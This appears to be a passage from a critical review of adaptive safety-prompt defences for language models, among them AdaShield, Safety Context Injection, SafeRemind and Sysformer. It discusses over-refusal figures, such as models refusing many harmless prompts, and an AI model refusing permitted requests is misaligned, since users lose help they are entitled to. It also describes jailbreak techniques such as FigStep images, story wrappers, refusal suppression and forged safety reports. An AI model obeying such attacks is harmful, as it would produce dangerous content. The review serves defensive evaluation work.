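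CCLUB looks less impressive in a separate comparison with an epsilon-greedy rule, which uses the prompt with the best results so far 90% of the time and a random prompt the other 10%. The table shows the total reward over 5,000 requests and the average shortfall from the best prompt on test requests.

| Clusters | CCLUB reward | Epsilon-greedy reward | CCLUB shortfall | Epsilon-greedy shortfall |
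|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2603.65 | 2600.07 | 0.2899 | 0.3117 |
| 30 | 2609.80 | 2608.04 | 0.2806 | 0.3094 |
| 50 | 2623.29 | 2619.54 | 0.2701 | 0.3081 |
| 100 | 2613.56 | 2583.49 | 0.2733 | 0.3186 |
| 200 | 2598.44 | 2570.87 | 0.2741 | 0.3240 |

At the default of 50 clusters, CCLUB's reward is only 0.14% higher than that of epsilon-greedy, a very simple rule, and the difference is well within the ±13.95 margin reported for epsilon-greedy. If the 5.04% lead over the "strongest baseline" came from comparable runs, that baseline would have scored only about 2,497, and epsilon-greedy would have easily beaten it. The two experiments may differ, but the 5.04% figure probably overstates the benefit of CCLUB's added complexity.

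The shortfalls are better evidence for CCLUB, since its advantage there is much larger than the margins of error. But a shortfall of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 is big. Noise may account for some of it, because the best of 90 noisy scores will usually be too high, but the router's choices are probably still much worse than the best in the pool.

None of the experiments tests a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks that unfold over several turns and suggest giving the router features that track the whole conversation, but they did not try this.

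### AdaShield's pool of defence prompts

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier router built specifically to stop jailbreaks of models that take images as well as text. The paper studies two attacks that hide the harmful request in the image. In FigStep, the image shows a heading such as "Steps to Manufacture Illegal Drugs" above an empty numbered list, and harmless-looking text asks the model to fill in the items. QR pairs similar text with images related to a harmful query.

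Wang and colleagues first wrote a fixed prompt by hand, instructing the model to examine the image for harmful text or objects, to reply "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous, and otherwise to carry out the instruction. They then started a pool of prompts with it. Whenever the target model complied with a harmful training request, they gave the failed prompt and the harmful answer to a second language model, the "defender". The defender wrote a new prompt with rules for that topic, and the cycle repeated until the target refused.

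Wang and colleagues tested each successful prompt on a small validation set and had GPT-4 rephrase the ones they kept. They explain in the appendix that a prompt could enter the pool as long as attacks succeeded against it less than 80% of the time, which is a low bar. AdaShield stores each prompt with the harmful request that led to it.

When a new request arrives, AdaShield finds the most similar stored request using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. AdaShield then attaches the prompt stored with that request to the new one. If the similarity is below 0.7, AdaShield treats the new request as harmless and adds nothing.

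Wang and colleagues also tested a version that picks a prompt from the pool at random, which helps separate the benefit of better prompts from the benefit of matching them to requests. These are the attack success rates on two of the three models.

| Model and attack | No defence | Fixed prompt | Random prompt from pool | Matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, QR | 75.75% | 24.43% | 18.20% | 15.22% |
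| LLaVA 1.5, FigStep | 70.47% | 26.05% | 11.67% | 10.47% |
| CogVLM, QR | 83.62% | 16.07% | 4.56% | 1.37% |
| CogVLM, FigStep | 85.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the third model, MiniGPT-v2, the fixed prompt already cut the success rate of both attacks to zero. Where there was room for improvement, most of the gain came from the quality of the pool. On LLaVA with QR, switching from the fixed prompt to a random one from the pool lowered the success rate by 6.2 points, and matching the prompt to the request lowered it by another 3.0. With FigStep, the drops were 14.4 and 1.2 points. The best single prompt from the pool might have done nearly as well as the router, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

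They counted refusals by keyword, and their list includes "avoid" and "Hello!", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. They had also told the defender to aim for replies beginning "I am sorry", another phrase on the list. When GPT judged the answers instead, FigStep's success rate on LLaVA was 22.33% with matched prompts and 35.58% with the fixed prompt. The router still did better than the fixed prompt, but the attack success rates were about twice those from the keyword count.

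*MMJ-Bench* (2024), a later comparison of attacks and defences, retested AdaShield on six models. On the QR attacks, by then renamed MM-SafetyBench, the average success rate was about 22% without a defence, 3.5% with AdaShield's fixed prompt and 2.0% with the matched prompts, so the fixed prompt again accounted for most of the reduction. On LLaVA 1.6, the matched prompts did worse than the fixed one, with attack success rates of 2.9% and 0.5% respectively.

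AdaShield's router had its clearest advantage over the fixed prompt on harmless requests. On MM-Vet, a 100-point test of general vision and language skills, CogVLM scored 50.0 without a defence, 45.9 with the fixed prompt and 51.0 with the router. For MiniGPT-v2, the scores were 14.8, 1.4 and 13.9. The similarity threshold probably explains most of the router's advantage, because MM-Vet's questions look little like the stored attacks and so the router would usually have added no prompt.

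The hard cases for a similarity rule are harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a photo of a half-finished shopping list with a request to complete it. MM-Vet was not designed to test these. AdaShield stores only harmful requests, so a harmless request that closely resembles one will tend to retrieve a prompt written to produce a refusal. One stored prompt requires answers to financial questions to begin with "I am sorry" and offer no suggestions, so an ordinary question about savings that retrieves it will probably be refused.

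### Choosing by recognised intent

A router can also sort requests by what the user seems to want. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) includes this as one stage of a larger safety system for small language models. The deployer defines a set of intents and gives examples of each. The system finds the examples most similar to the incoming request and passes them to a language model, which assigns an intent. The intent determines how the system handles the request. If the user seems to be at risk of self-harm, for instance, the system can give the frozen model an instruction that mentions this risk and explains how to respond.

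Deployers can read and edit these rules, and the language model can use the meaning of the request as well as its similarity to the examples. On a test with 77 kinds of banking query, the model classified 82.72% correctly, compared with 27.77% when it saw only the definitions. Because the test covered only banking queries, it does not measure how well the model recognises danger.

SAFESHIELD also checks requests before routing them and checks answers before releasing them. With all its stages active, only 0.25% of 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench succeeded. When Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary removed both checks but kept the routing and document retrieval, 16.5% succeeded, compared with 15.75% for the undefended model. That is only three more prompts, but it gives no sign that choosing a handling instruction made the model safer. The rejection rate for harmful prompts was also lower with routing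 and retrieval (71.8%) than for the undefended model (84.2%). Different intents or better instructions might have helped, but the checks clearly account for the low attack success rate here.

In *SHIELD*, by Ren, Dras and Naseem, a safety classifier picks written guidance for the request's category of risk, and the system can then block the request, reframe it or forward it. Blocking is useful when no instruction is likely to make the frozen model respond safely.

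### When no stored prompt fits

AdaShield adds no safety prompt to a request that does not resemble anything in the pool. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which uses AdaShield as a baseline in multi-turn conversations, describes this as a way to avoid unnecessary caution. However, a new type of attack can also reach the model without a safety prompt, which would not happen with a fixed prompt. Raising the similarity threshold spares more harmless requests from the safety prompt but lets more attacks through. The deployer could instead attach the handwritten prompt to requests that match nothing in the pool, but that prompt produced lower MM-Vet scores.

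To test how well the stored prompts work on new topics, Wang and colleagues built one pool using only topics such as fraud and hate speech, then tried it on harder ones such as legal opinions and financial advice. The attack success rate on the harder topics was 27.38%, compared with 16.82% for a pool built from all topics. The limited pool was still useful on topics it had not covered, though these attacks used the same format as the ones in training.

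When no existing cluster covers a request, CCLUB creates a new cluster and links it to all the others in both networks. Because CCLUB pools data along chains of links, the new cluster reconnects every group that the router had separated. Harmless and risky clusters then share data again until the router cuts enough of the new links. The experiments assigned every request to the nearest existing cluster, so they would not have revealed this problem.

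After creating a new cluster, CCLUB still has to choose from the same 90 prompts. If all of them handle the new kind of request badly, it can at best find the least bad one. Zhang and colleagues leave generating new prompts to future work.

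## Adding a written warning when a request looks risky

A prompt module can write a warning about the particular request instead of choosing a stored prompt. In *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the defender, first examines each request, then either blocks it or forwards it with a written report on its risks.

Xu and colleagues had in mind reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can look more cautious than the answer that follows. Under an attack called DRA, a judge model rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 3.28 on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5 and its final answers 4.19. A report that identifies the hidden risk might lead the model to carry the caution in its reasoning into its answer.

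### Block or report

For a request *x* and a frozen model M, the system returns

a standard refusal if Φ(*x*) = 1, or M(R ⊕ *x*) if Φ(*x*) = 0

where Φ is the defender's decision, R is its report and ⊕ again means "joined end to end". Every request that gets past the defender carries a report, even a harmless one.

In the simpler of two versions, a guard classifier with 4 billion parameters reads the request once and writes a short assessment. A text-matching rule extracts a label (Safe, Controversial or Unsafe) and any categories of risk from the assessment. The system refuses Unsafe requests. For the others, it fills in a template with the label and categories, marks where the resulting report begins and ends, and puts the report before the user's words.

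The frozen model therefore never receives a report with the label Unsafe. If the guard misses a disguised attack, its report labels the attack Safe. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with an "educational framework" about the methods criminals use to steal personal information. The guard labels the request Safe, and the frozen model calls the framework "ethically sound" and offers suggestions. The report may have made this answer worse, but there is no answer generated without the report for comparison.

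The second version replaces the guard with a language-model agent that has four tools. One extracts the people and objects in the request and the relationships between them. Another looks for sensitive keywords and known jailbreak patterns. The other two are classifiers, one for signs of prompt injection or harmful content and one for broad categories such as violence. At each step, the agent uses the request and the evidence so far to decide whether to run another tool or stop, up to a fixed number of steps. It then writes a report and recommends Block, Flag or Allow. Flag and Allow both forward the request, but Flag adds a clear caution.

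Suppose a user says they are writing a heist novel and asks how a character could get into a pharmacy without setting off the alarm. The agent might write this report (an invented example in the paper's format):

> Safety level: Suspicious
>
> Confidence: Medium
>
> Risk categories: Illegal activity
>
> Analysis: The request is framed as fiction but asks for steps that would defeat a real alarm.
>
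> Recommended action: Flag

The frozen model could then write the scene but leave out the working details, which a plain block would not allow. In the identity-theft example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged the request, and the frozen model referred to the assessment and discussed prevention instead. An agent running on GPT-OSS-20B blocked the same request. A teacher preparing a real lesson on identity theft would get some help only from the first system.

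### Attack success and toxicity

Xu and colleagues protected DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Instruct and their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking. They took harmful requests from the AdvBench and GPTFuzz collections and used five attacks. DarkCite adds citations to a request. DRA disguises the request and gets the model to reconstruct it. Two versions of Chain-of-Lure wrap the request in a story, one in a single turn and the other over several. AutoRAN targets the model's reasoning about safety. The table gives the attack success rate and average toxicity of Qwen3-Thinking's final answers on AdvBench.

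| Attack | No defence | One-pass guard | Agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent on GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCite | 82% / 1.00 | 20% / 1.01 | 7% / 1.00 | 25% / 1.00 |
| DRA | 98% / 3.18 | 67% / 2.33 | 1% / 1.00 | 15% / 1.07 |
| Chain-of-Lure, one turn | 75% / 2.04 | 46% / 1.23 | 7% / 1.04 | 26% / 1.05 |
| Chain-of-Lure, several turns | 100% / 2.26 | 69% / 1.34 | 54% / 1.39 | 50% / 1.04 |
| AutoRAN | 88% / 2.77 | 70% / 1.30 | 54% / 1.05 | 27% / 1.04 |

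The guard lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 88.6% to 54.4%, and the two agents lowered it to 24.6% and 28.6%. On GPTFuzz, the average fell from 80.4% to 48.2% with the guard and to about 19% with either agent.

Results were similar for the DeepSeek models. On AdvBench, DarkCite's success rate against DeepSeek-R1 fell from 75% to 14% with the guard and to 3% with the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent. AutoRAN's success rate fell from 93% to 54% with the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent and to 24% with the GPT-OSS agent. On GPTFuzz, AutoRAN's toxicity on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 4.42 to 1.38 with the guard and to 1.18 and 1.12 with the two agents.

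However, the two measures sometimes contradict each other. The first counts any answer without a stock phrase of refusal or redirection as a successful attack, while the second gives a toxicity score of 1 to a refusal or a safe redirection. DarkCite succeeded against undefended Qwen3-Thinking 82% of the time, yet the average toxicity of the model's answers rounded to 1.00. Since each test had at most 520 requests, no more than two answers could have scored above 1. Xu and colleagues list the fall in successful attacks from 82% to 20% among the guard's clearest gains, but it seems to reflect a change in wording more than a reduction in harm.

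The same problem probably makes the agents look worse than they are. With the GPT-OSS agent, half of the multi-turn Chain-of-Lure attacks still count as successes, but an average toxicity of 1.04 means fewer than 5% of the answers were rated above 1. Toxicity is probably the better measure here, although the judge was DeepSeek-V3, one of the models under test.

### Was it the report or the blocking?

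Every blocked request gets a toxicity of 1, so a defender that only blocked requests, like an ordinary guard classifier, would also improve these scores. Xu and colleagues do not report how many requests each defender blocked, and they did not run an ablation (a test with one component removed) to separate the effect of blocking from that of the injected text. The benefit of the injected text is therefore unproven. They could have measured it by blocking the same requests and forwarding the rest with and without the report. A third condition, with the same fixed self-reminder on every request, would have tested whether the report's specific content matters.

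The published figures allow a rough check of whether blocking alone explains the drop in toxicity. With the guard in place, 70% of the AutoRAN attacks in the table still count as successes, so the guard can have blocked at most 30% (assuming the refusal count includes the system's own refusals). Blocking a request lowers its toxicity score by at most 4 points, from 5 to 1, so blocking 30% of the requests could lower the average by at most 1.2 points, from 2.77 to 1.57. The average fell to 1.30, so something else apparently made the remaining answers less harmful.

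Blocking alone can't account for the fall in toxicity on AutoRAN, though it could in every other cell of the table. The guard's report is the obvious explanation for the difference, and variation between runs may have contributed. But the reports only ever say Safe or Controversial, so perhaps any official-looking text in front of an AutoRAN prompt disrupts the attack.

Two further analyses by Xu and colleagues are inconclusive. In the first, they used a sentence encoder to convert the agents' reports and the models' reasoning into lists of numbers. When plotted, the reports often lay close to the reasoning that followed. Two texts about the same request would tend to be close anyway, and they accept that the plots do not prove a causal effect. In the second, they ran 24 tests of whether the defences narrowed the gap between reasoning and final answer. The gap was narrower with the defences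 in all 24, but only one difference had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Each test compared just five attacks, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

They also didn't test harmless requests, although they say the defender should preserve useful behaviour on them. So we don't know how many harmless requests the defenders block, or whether a report makes the frozen model refuse more of those that get through.

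The guard's report averages about 28 tokens, and the agents' reports average about 303 on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 186 on GPT-OSS-20B. These figures count only the text of the report. An agent may also call a large model several times before the frozen model can start. Xu and colleagues don't say how many tokens or how much delay these calls add.

### Interrupting the model's reasoning

A warning can also come after the frozen model has started working on a request. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose SafeRemind, which inserts a warning into a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

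Kim and colleagues first gave 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They then used GPT-4.1 to label each paragraph of the reasoning in the 87 usable responses. Paragraphs with questions about whether the request was acceptable made up 15% of the reasoning behind safe answers and 4% of the reasoning behind unsafe ones. SafeRemind adds such a question when the reasoning might otherwise lack one.

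The timing depends on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and *p* is that token's probability. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.33. SafeRemind checks H at each line break in the reasoning and inserts the passage the first time H falls below 0.5. By default, it does this at most once per response.

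The warning interrupts the model when it is most certain. Kim and colleagues had found that average entropy was lower before the self-questioning paragraphs (1.30) than before the other kinds (about 1.5). They interpret low entropy as a "decision-locking" point, where the model has committed to a line of reasoning and will continue along it unless something makes it reconsider. That is a lot to infer from a small difference, since entropy can also be low simply because the next word is obvious. The trigger does not measure danger, and a maths problem can also set it off, so the frozen model still has to judge the risk.

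The passage is written by hand in the first person, so that it reads like the model's own reasoning. It opens with "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", lists 14 kinds of harm that rule out an answer, and adds that a disclaimer may not be enough. Llama Guard, the classifier that scored the answers, also sorts harm into 14 categories. If Kim and colleagues based their list on those categories, the scores partly measure how well the model follows the classifier's rules.

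They compared the entropy trigger with reminders in fixed positions on the 7-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems.

| Position of the reminder | Safe answers on JailbreakBench | Refusals of safe XSTest questions | Correct on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
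| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning, at low entropy | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The trigger gave only slightly more safe answers than a reminder in the prompt, but it preserved far more of the model's maths ability. By a keyword count on XSTest, the model refused 64.5% of unsafe questions, up from 33.5% when undefended. It also refused safe questions more than four times as often, but the gap between the two refusal rates still widened from 29.1 to 45.3 points.

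This comparison comes closer than anything in Xu and colleagues' paper to isolating the value of adapting a warning. It does not show that entropy is the right signal, because the trigger may help simply by interrupting less often. Inserting the passage equally often at random line breaks would test that.

On four other reasoning models, the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench rose by 3 to 31 points. The largest gain was on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, from 67% to 98%, and the smallest was on AM-Thinking-v1, which started at 88%.

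Kim and colleagues also had the model write its own reminder for each request. With these reminders, 68% of answers were safe, compared with 90% with the handwritten passage. They found that the generated reminders were often ambiguous in tone, and suggest that the harmful request had influenced them. This counts against the idea that a tailored warning should work better than a standard one. But the same small model that needed protection wrote the reminders, and a stronger or separate model might write better ones.

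SafeRemind also kept between 88% and 97% of answers safe under four jailbreak attacks, but these attacks were a weak test. Three of the four raised the undefended model's safety score above its score on plain requests, by as much as 15 points, so they often failed to produce harmful answers. Kim and colleagues also prepared the attacks against the undefended model, so none was adaptive.

Deployers need more access to the model for SafeRemind than for a written report, because they must read the token probabilities during generation and insert text partway through the reasoning. An API that returns only finished answers does not allow this.

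### Claude's reminders

Anthropic has built triggered warnings into its Claude apps. The published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which appears in English in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), tells the model that it may receive reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The version dated November 9, 2026 names six:

- image_reminder
- cyber_warning
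- system_warning
- ethics_reminder
- ip_reminder
- long_conversation_reminder

The practice goes back at least a year. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) includes a prompt from November 24, 2025 that lists the first five. That prompt describes the long-conversation reminder separately, with the explanation that Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation. The January 18, 2026 version added that reminder to the list.

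Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's own message, so a user could try to imitate it. Anthropic therefore tells Claude in the system prompt that it never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive. Xu and colleagues' reports lack this protection because a genuine report can classify a request as safe. An attacker could paste in a fake report that does so, though none of Xu and colleagues' five attacks does this.

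The prompt does not give the wording of the reminders or say what triggers each one. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, which are prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, that detect policy violations as they happen. These classifiers may trigger the reminders. Anthropic says the published core prompt is only one version, used for some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that were missing from its published prompt. Claude attributed these rules to unpublished blocks that depend on the features in use, though a model's account of its own instructions is not fully reliable.

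Anthropic does not appear to have published figures on how often the reminders fire, how much harm they prevent or how many harmless conversations they disrupt. Its figure for a different safeguard, which sends some Claude Fable requests to Opus 5 instead, can't be used to estimate any of these. According to a company blog post quoted in the Opus 5 prompt, that safeguard is triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests.

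Users' accounts of these warnings are anecdotal. In *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, the blogger usize reports that Claude readily discussed its system prompt's mention of an ethics reminder but stopped once it had received one. In later tests, the blogger was immediately switched from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4. If a warning can also lead to a change of model, users cannot easily tell which one changed the answers.

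In *The truth about long conversation reminders*, Codependent AI argues that Anthropic's safety instructions do damage when the model applies them without context. It says the model cannot distinguish a person who is dissociating from one who is using an established symbolic style with an established partner, unless someone has explained the situation in writing beforehand. One blog post cannot show how common this problem is. But if the long-conversation reminder depends only on length, its trigger does not distinguish between these two people either.

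## Sysformer: rewriting the system prompt in embedding space

Sysformer gives the frozen model a soft prompt, whereas written reports and reminders give it text. For each request, Sysformer computes new embeddings from those of the deployer's system prompt. Sharma and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Visa Research, released it in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

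The design borrows from models that handle both images and text. Some of these connect a frozen image model to a frozen language model through a few trained attention layers. Sharma and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as if they were different kinds of input, like images and text, and train similar layers to connect them.

### How Sysformer computes the prompt

Suppose the system prompt has *k* tokens, the request has *n* tokens and each embedding has *d* numbers. The embedding table turns the system prompt into a *k* × *d* matrix S and the request into an *n* × *d* matrix P. Sysformer starts from Ŝ₀ = S and computes

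Ŝₗ = CrossAttention(SelfAttention(Ŝₗ₋₁), P) for *l* = 1 and 2

The frozen model then receives Ŝ₂ ⊕ P, which is the rewritten system prompt followed by the user's unchanged request.

Self-attention lets the positions in the system prompt exchange information with one another. Cross-attention gives each position information from the request. It scores every request token for relevance to that position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens. Each attention layer has four "heads", which do this in parallel with different trained parameters.

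By the second round, each position holds some information from the request, which can affect what it attends to next. With the question about killing a Python process, for instance, the first round might pick up "kill" and the second might attend to words such as "Python" that make it harmless. The result still has *k* rows, so the frozen model processes no more tokens than before.

Sysformer receives the request as raw embeddings, in which "kill" has the same numbers whatever the words around it, and the published equations include no marker of word position. Unless the code adds one, Sysformer would produce exactly the same system prompt for "Explain how to detect poison, not how to make it" and "Explain how to make poison, not how to detect it". The frozen model processes the words in order, so it might still distinguish the two requests.

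Sharma and colleagues also tried giving Sysformer the output of two sentence-embedding models, Linq and SFR, which do process words in context. Results on JailbreakBench were broadly similar, except that one frozen model refused far fewer harmful requests, and the raw embeddings did best overall. Context seems to have added little on this test, but that may be because JailbreakBench's requests are short and direct, so the result may not hold in general use.

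### What the training rewards

Training updates Sysformer's weights but not the frozen model's. It uses prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and combines four losses with an optional fifth.

The refusal loss applies to harmful prompts. It is

−log p(refusal | Ŝ₂ ⊕ P)

averaged over the tokens of a fixed refusal, so it falls as the frozen model becomes more likely to produce that refusal. The wording used in the experiments was "I cannot help you with that". (The main text gives a different sentence, which the appendix corrects.)

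A model trained on this loss alone could learn to refuse everything, so Sysformer adds a compliance loss of the same form for harmless prompts. The target answer is either a template, "Sure here is" followed by the request, or the frozen model's own response under the original system prompt. The second option can fail when the frozen model is overcautious. Llama-2-7B refused 70% of the harmless test prompts under the original system prompt. If it refused harmless training prompts at a similar rate, most of the "compliant" targets would be refusals. None of the ten best Sysformer configurations used self-generated answers.

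The classification loss keeps harmful and harmless requests distinguishable inside the frozen model, much like the harmfulness loss in Zheng and colleagues' DRO. A linear classifier uses the final hidden state Z to estimate the probability that the request is harmful, ŷ = σ(*w*ᵀZ + *b*). The loss is −log ŷ for a harmful request and −log(1 − ŷ) for a harmless one. The classifier is trained together with Sysformer and is not used after training.

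The reconstruction loss, ‖Ŝ₂ − S‖², penalises the distance between the new system prompt and the original. A tutoring company's prompt contains instructions about subjects, tone and age group, and Sysformer could overwrite these while optimising for refusals. The combined objective is

total loss = refusal + *w*₁ × compliance + *w*₂ × classification + *w*₃ × reconstruction

where the deployer chooses the weights. The optional fifth loss uses Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers. After going through the labelled prompts, the procedure takes a separate training step to make Alpaca's answers more probable, so that Sysformer does not become too specialised in refusing and complying.

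In four of the ten best configurations, the weight on the reconstruction loss was zero, so nothing in training explicitly kept the system prompt close to the original. The original was also very short, consisting of the first two sentences of Llama 2's official safety prompt, which instruct the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. These experiments therefore don't show whether the rewriting would preserve a long, detailed system prompt.

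### Results on plain requests

Sharma and colleagues tested Sysformer on five models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already refused most harmful requests, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B refused few. The researchers trained on 70% of each prompt collection and tested on the other 30%, which for JailbreakBench meant 30 harmful and 30 harmless test prompts. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each response was a refusal.

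Sysformer was compared with the two-sentence default prompt and with a fixed soft prompt trained on the same losses. In each cell below, the first number is the refusal rate on harmful JailbreakBench prompts and the second is the rate on harmless ones.

| Model | Default prompt | Fixed soft prompt | Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33.3% / 6.7% | 40.0% / 6.7% | 93.3% / 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.0% / 3.3% | 16.7% / 3.3% | 90.0% / 20.0% |
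| Llama-2-7B | 100% / 70.0% | 100% / 56.7% | 90.0% / 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 30.0% | 100% / 30.0% | 96.7% / 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.3% / 13.3% | 86.7% / 13.3% | 100% / 10.0% |

Sysformer widened the refusal gap on every model, from 30.0 to 83.3 points on Llama-2 and from 26.7 to 76.7 on Zephyr. Zephyr and Phi refused many more harmful prompts, but also a few more harmless ones. The two Llama models refused far fewer harmless prompts, but also slightly fewer harmful ones. Only Mistral refused both more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

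The abstract's headline figures use two different kinds of percentage. The "upto 80%" gain in refusals of harmful prompts is an 80-percentage-point rise in Phi's refusal rate. The "upto 90%" gain in compliance with safe prompts appears to be the relative fall in Llama-2's refusals of those prompts, from 70% to 6.7%, which is a 63-percentage-point rise in compliance.

On the 94 harmful test prompts from StrongREJECT, Sysformer raised Zephyr's refusals from 30 to 71, Phi's from 20 to 55 and Mistral's from 88 to 94. Llama-3.1 refused all 94 with either prompt. Llama-2's refusals fell from 93 to 76. Llama Guard rated all 94 of Llama-2's answers safe with the default prompt but only 76 with Sysformer. Llama-2 over-refused less with Sysformer, but many deployers would not accept 18 answers rated unsafe in exchange. Phi's refusal count understates its improvement, since Llama Guard rated 81 of its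 answers safe, up from 3.

The StrongREJECT experiments took their harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, so their low over-refusal is not independent evidence. These main results also come from training and testing on parts of the same collection, so they better indicate how Sysformer handles new requests of a familiar kind than how it would handle a real service's traffic.

### How much 30 prompts can tell us

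With 30 prompts, one changed answer moves a rate by 3.3 percentage points. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with an observed count, and it works better than the usual ± margin when the count is near zero or the maximum. The intervals below are for the two models that changed most clearly in opposite directions.

| Refusals on JailbreakBench | Default prompt | Sysformer |
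|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, harmful | 10 of 30 (19–51%) | 28 of 30 (79–98%) |
| Zephyr, harmless | 2 of 30 (2–21%) | 5 of 30 (7–34%) |
| Llama-2, harmful | 30 of 30 (89–100%) | 27 of 30 (74–97%) |
| Llama-2, harmless | 21 of 30 (52–83%) | 2 of 30 (2–21%) |

Sysformer makes Zephyr refuse more harmful prompts and Llama-2 answer more harmless ones, and both increases are far too large to be sampling error. The drawbacks are much less certain. Zephyr's true over-refusal rate with Sysformer could be about 7%, which would be almost no drawback, or about 34%, which would make it irritating to use.

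Llama-2 refused all 30 harmful JailbreakBench prompts with its default system prompt, and 27 of the same 30 with Sysformer. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so JailbreakBench alone gives only weak evidence that Sysformer made Llama-2 less safe. The net loss of 17 refusals on StrongREJECT is much harder to explain by chance.

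These intervals also assume that nobody used the test prompts to choose the settings, which the paper leaves unclear. The search covered two lengths of training, two learning rates, four compliance weights and two options for each of four other settings, which allows 256 combinations. Sharma and colleagues report the combination with the best total improvement in the two refusal rates, but they do not say which prompts they measured it on. They set aside a tenth of the training data for validation, but mention it only for early stopping, which ends training once performance on those prompts stops improving.

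For JailbreakBench, that validation set would have had only about 14 prompts. Choosing among so many combinations with so few prompts would be very noisy, though the test results would remain fair. Choosing on the test prompts would inflate the test results. For example, if 256 settings would each refuse 80% of harmful requests in the long run, and their results on 30 prompts were independent, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one refused 29 or more. Real settings share a model and test prompts, so their results are correlated and the inflation would be smaller. It could easily account for two or three extra refusals, but not plausibly for Zephyr's rise from 10 to 28.

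### Is the adaptation doing the work?

The same search chose the settings for the fixed soft prompt, so selection alone is unlikely to explain Sysformer's large lead over it. But that lead may not be strong evidence for adapting the prompt to each request, because the fixed soft prompt had suspiciously little effect. On Llama-3.1, all eight of its reported scores match the default prompt's. On each of the five models, it changed the number of refusals on the 30 harmful JailbreakBench prompts by at most two.

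Zheng and colleagues had much better results with DRO, which also attaches the same trained vectors to every request. The two studies used different losses and models, but Sharma and colleagues probably undertrained their fixed soft prompt.

The published training algorithm may explain this. As written, it updates the weights once per pass over the labelled data, so the longest training run, at 20 passes, had only 20 updates. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves each number by about the learning rate at each update, and the learning rate was at most 0.0001. Twenty updates would therefore move each number in the soft prompt by up to about 0.002, perhaps too little to change many answers. Sysformer would have had equally few updates, but it has many more weights, and small changes in all of them can add up to a large change in the output. If the actual code split the data into smaller batches,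 both methods would have had more updates and this explanation would be weaker.

The results table also appears to contain a copying error. On StrongREJECT, the scores for Llama-2 with the fixed soft prompt exactly match Zephyr's scores on JailbreakBench. They include a 40.00% refusal rate on harmful prompts, which is impossible with 94 prompts. That row should be ignored, which leaves no usable fixed-soft-prompt result for the case where Sysformer did worse than the default prompt.

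The default prompt was also an easy baseline to beat. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on an earlier Mistral model, its two sentences did far less to prevent harmful answers than the full Llama 2 prompt. A deployer of Zephyr or Phi could try the full prompt with little effort before training a module.

Swapping system prompts between requests would show more directly what the adaptation contributes. The researchers could compute a system prompt for every request, then attach each one to a different request with the same label. If the refusal rates stayed the same, Sysformer would in effect be a harm classifier with two prompts, one for refusing and one for answering. A drop would show that the details of each request matter.

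### Jailbreaks

When Sharma and colleagues trained Sysformer only on plain harmful requests, it did not protect the models against jailbreaks. They applied 16 attacks to the harmful JailbreakBench test prompts, and the models refused the attacked versions about as often as they did with the baseline system prompts. This is perhaps unsurprising after so little training on disguised requests. In the abstract, however, Sharma and colleagues claim that the results "generalize well to sophisticated jailbreaking attacks" without mentioning that this required attack examples in training.

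They then added attacked versions of the harmful training prompts, using six of the attacks:

- PAIR
- one form of PAP, which rewrites the request to be more persuasive
- distractors, which bury the request among tasks such as writing a recipe for chocolate chip cookies
- style injection, which demands long words, no punctuation and no use of "the"
- refusal suppression, which forbids apologies and disclaimers
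- one form of GCG

According to the main text, all the models except Phi then refused almost all jailbreak prompts, including types they had not seen in training. The evidence is a box plot of refusal rates across the attacks, and Sharma and colleagues do not give the rates as numbers.

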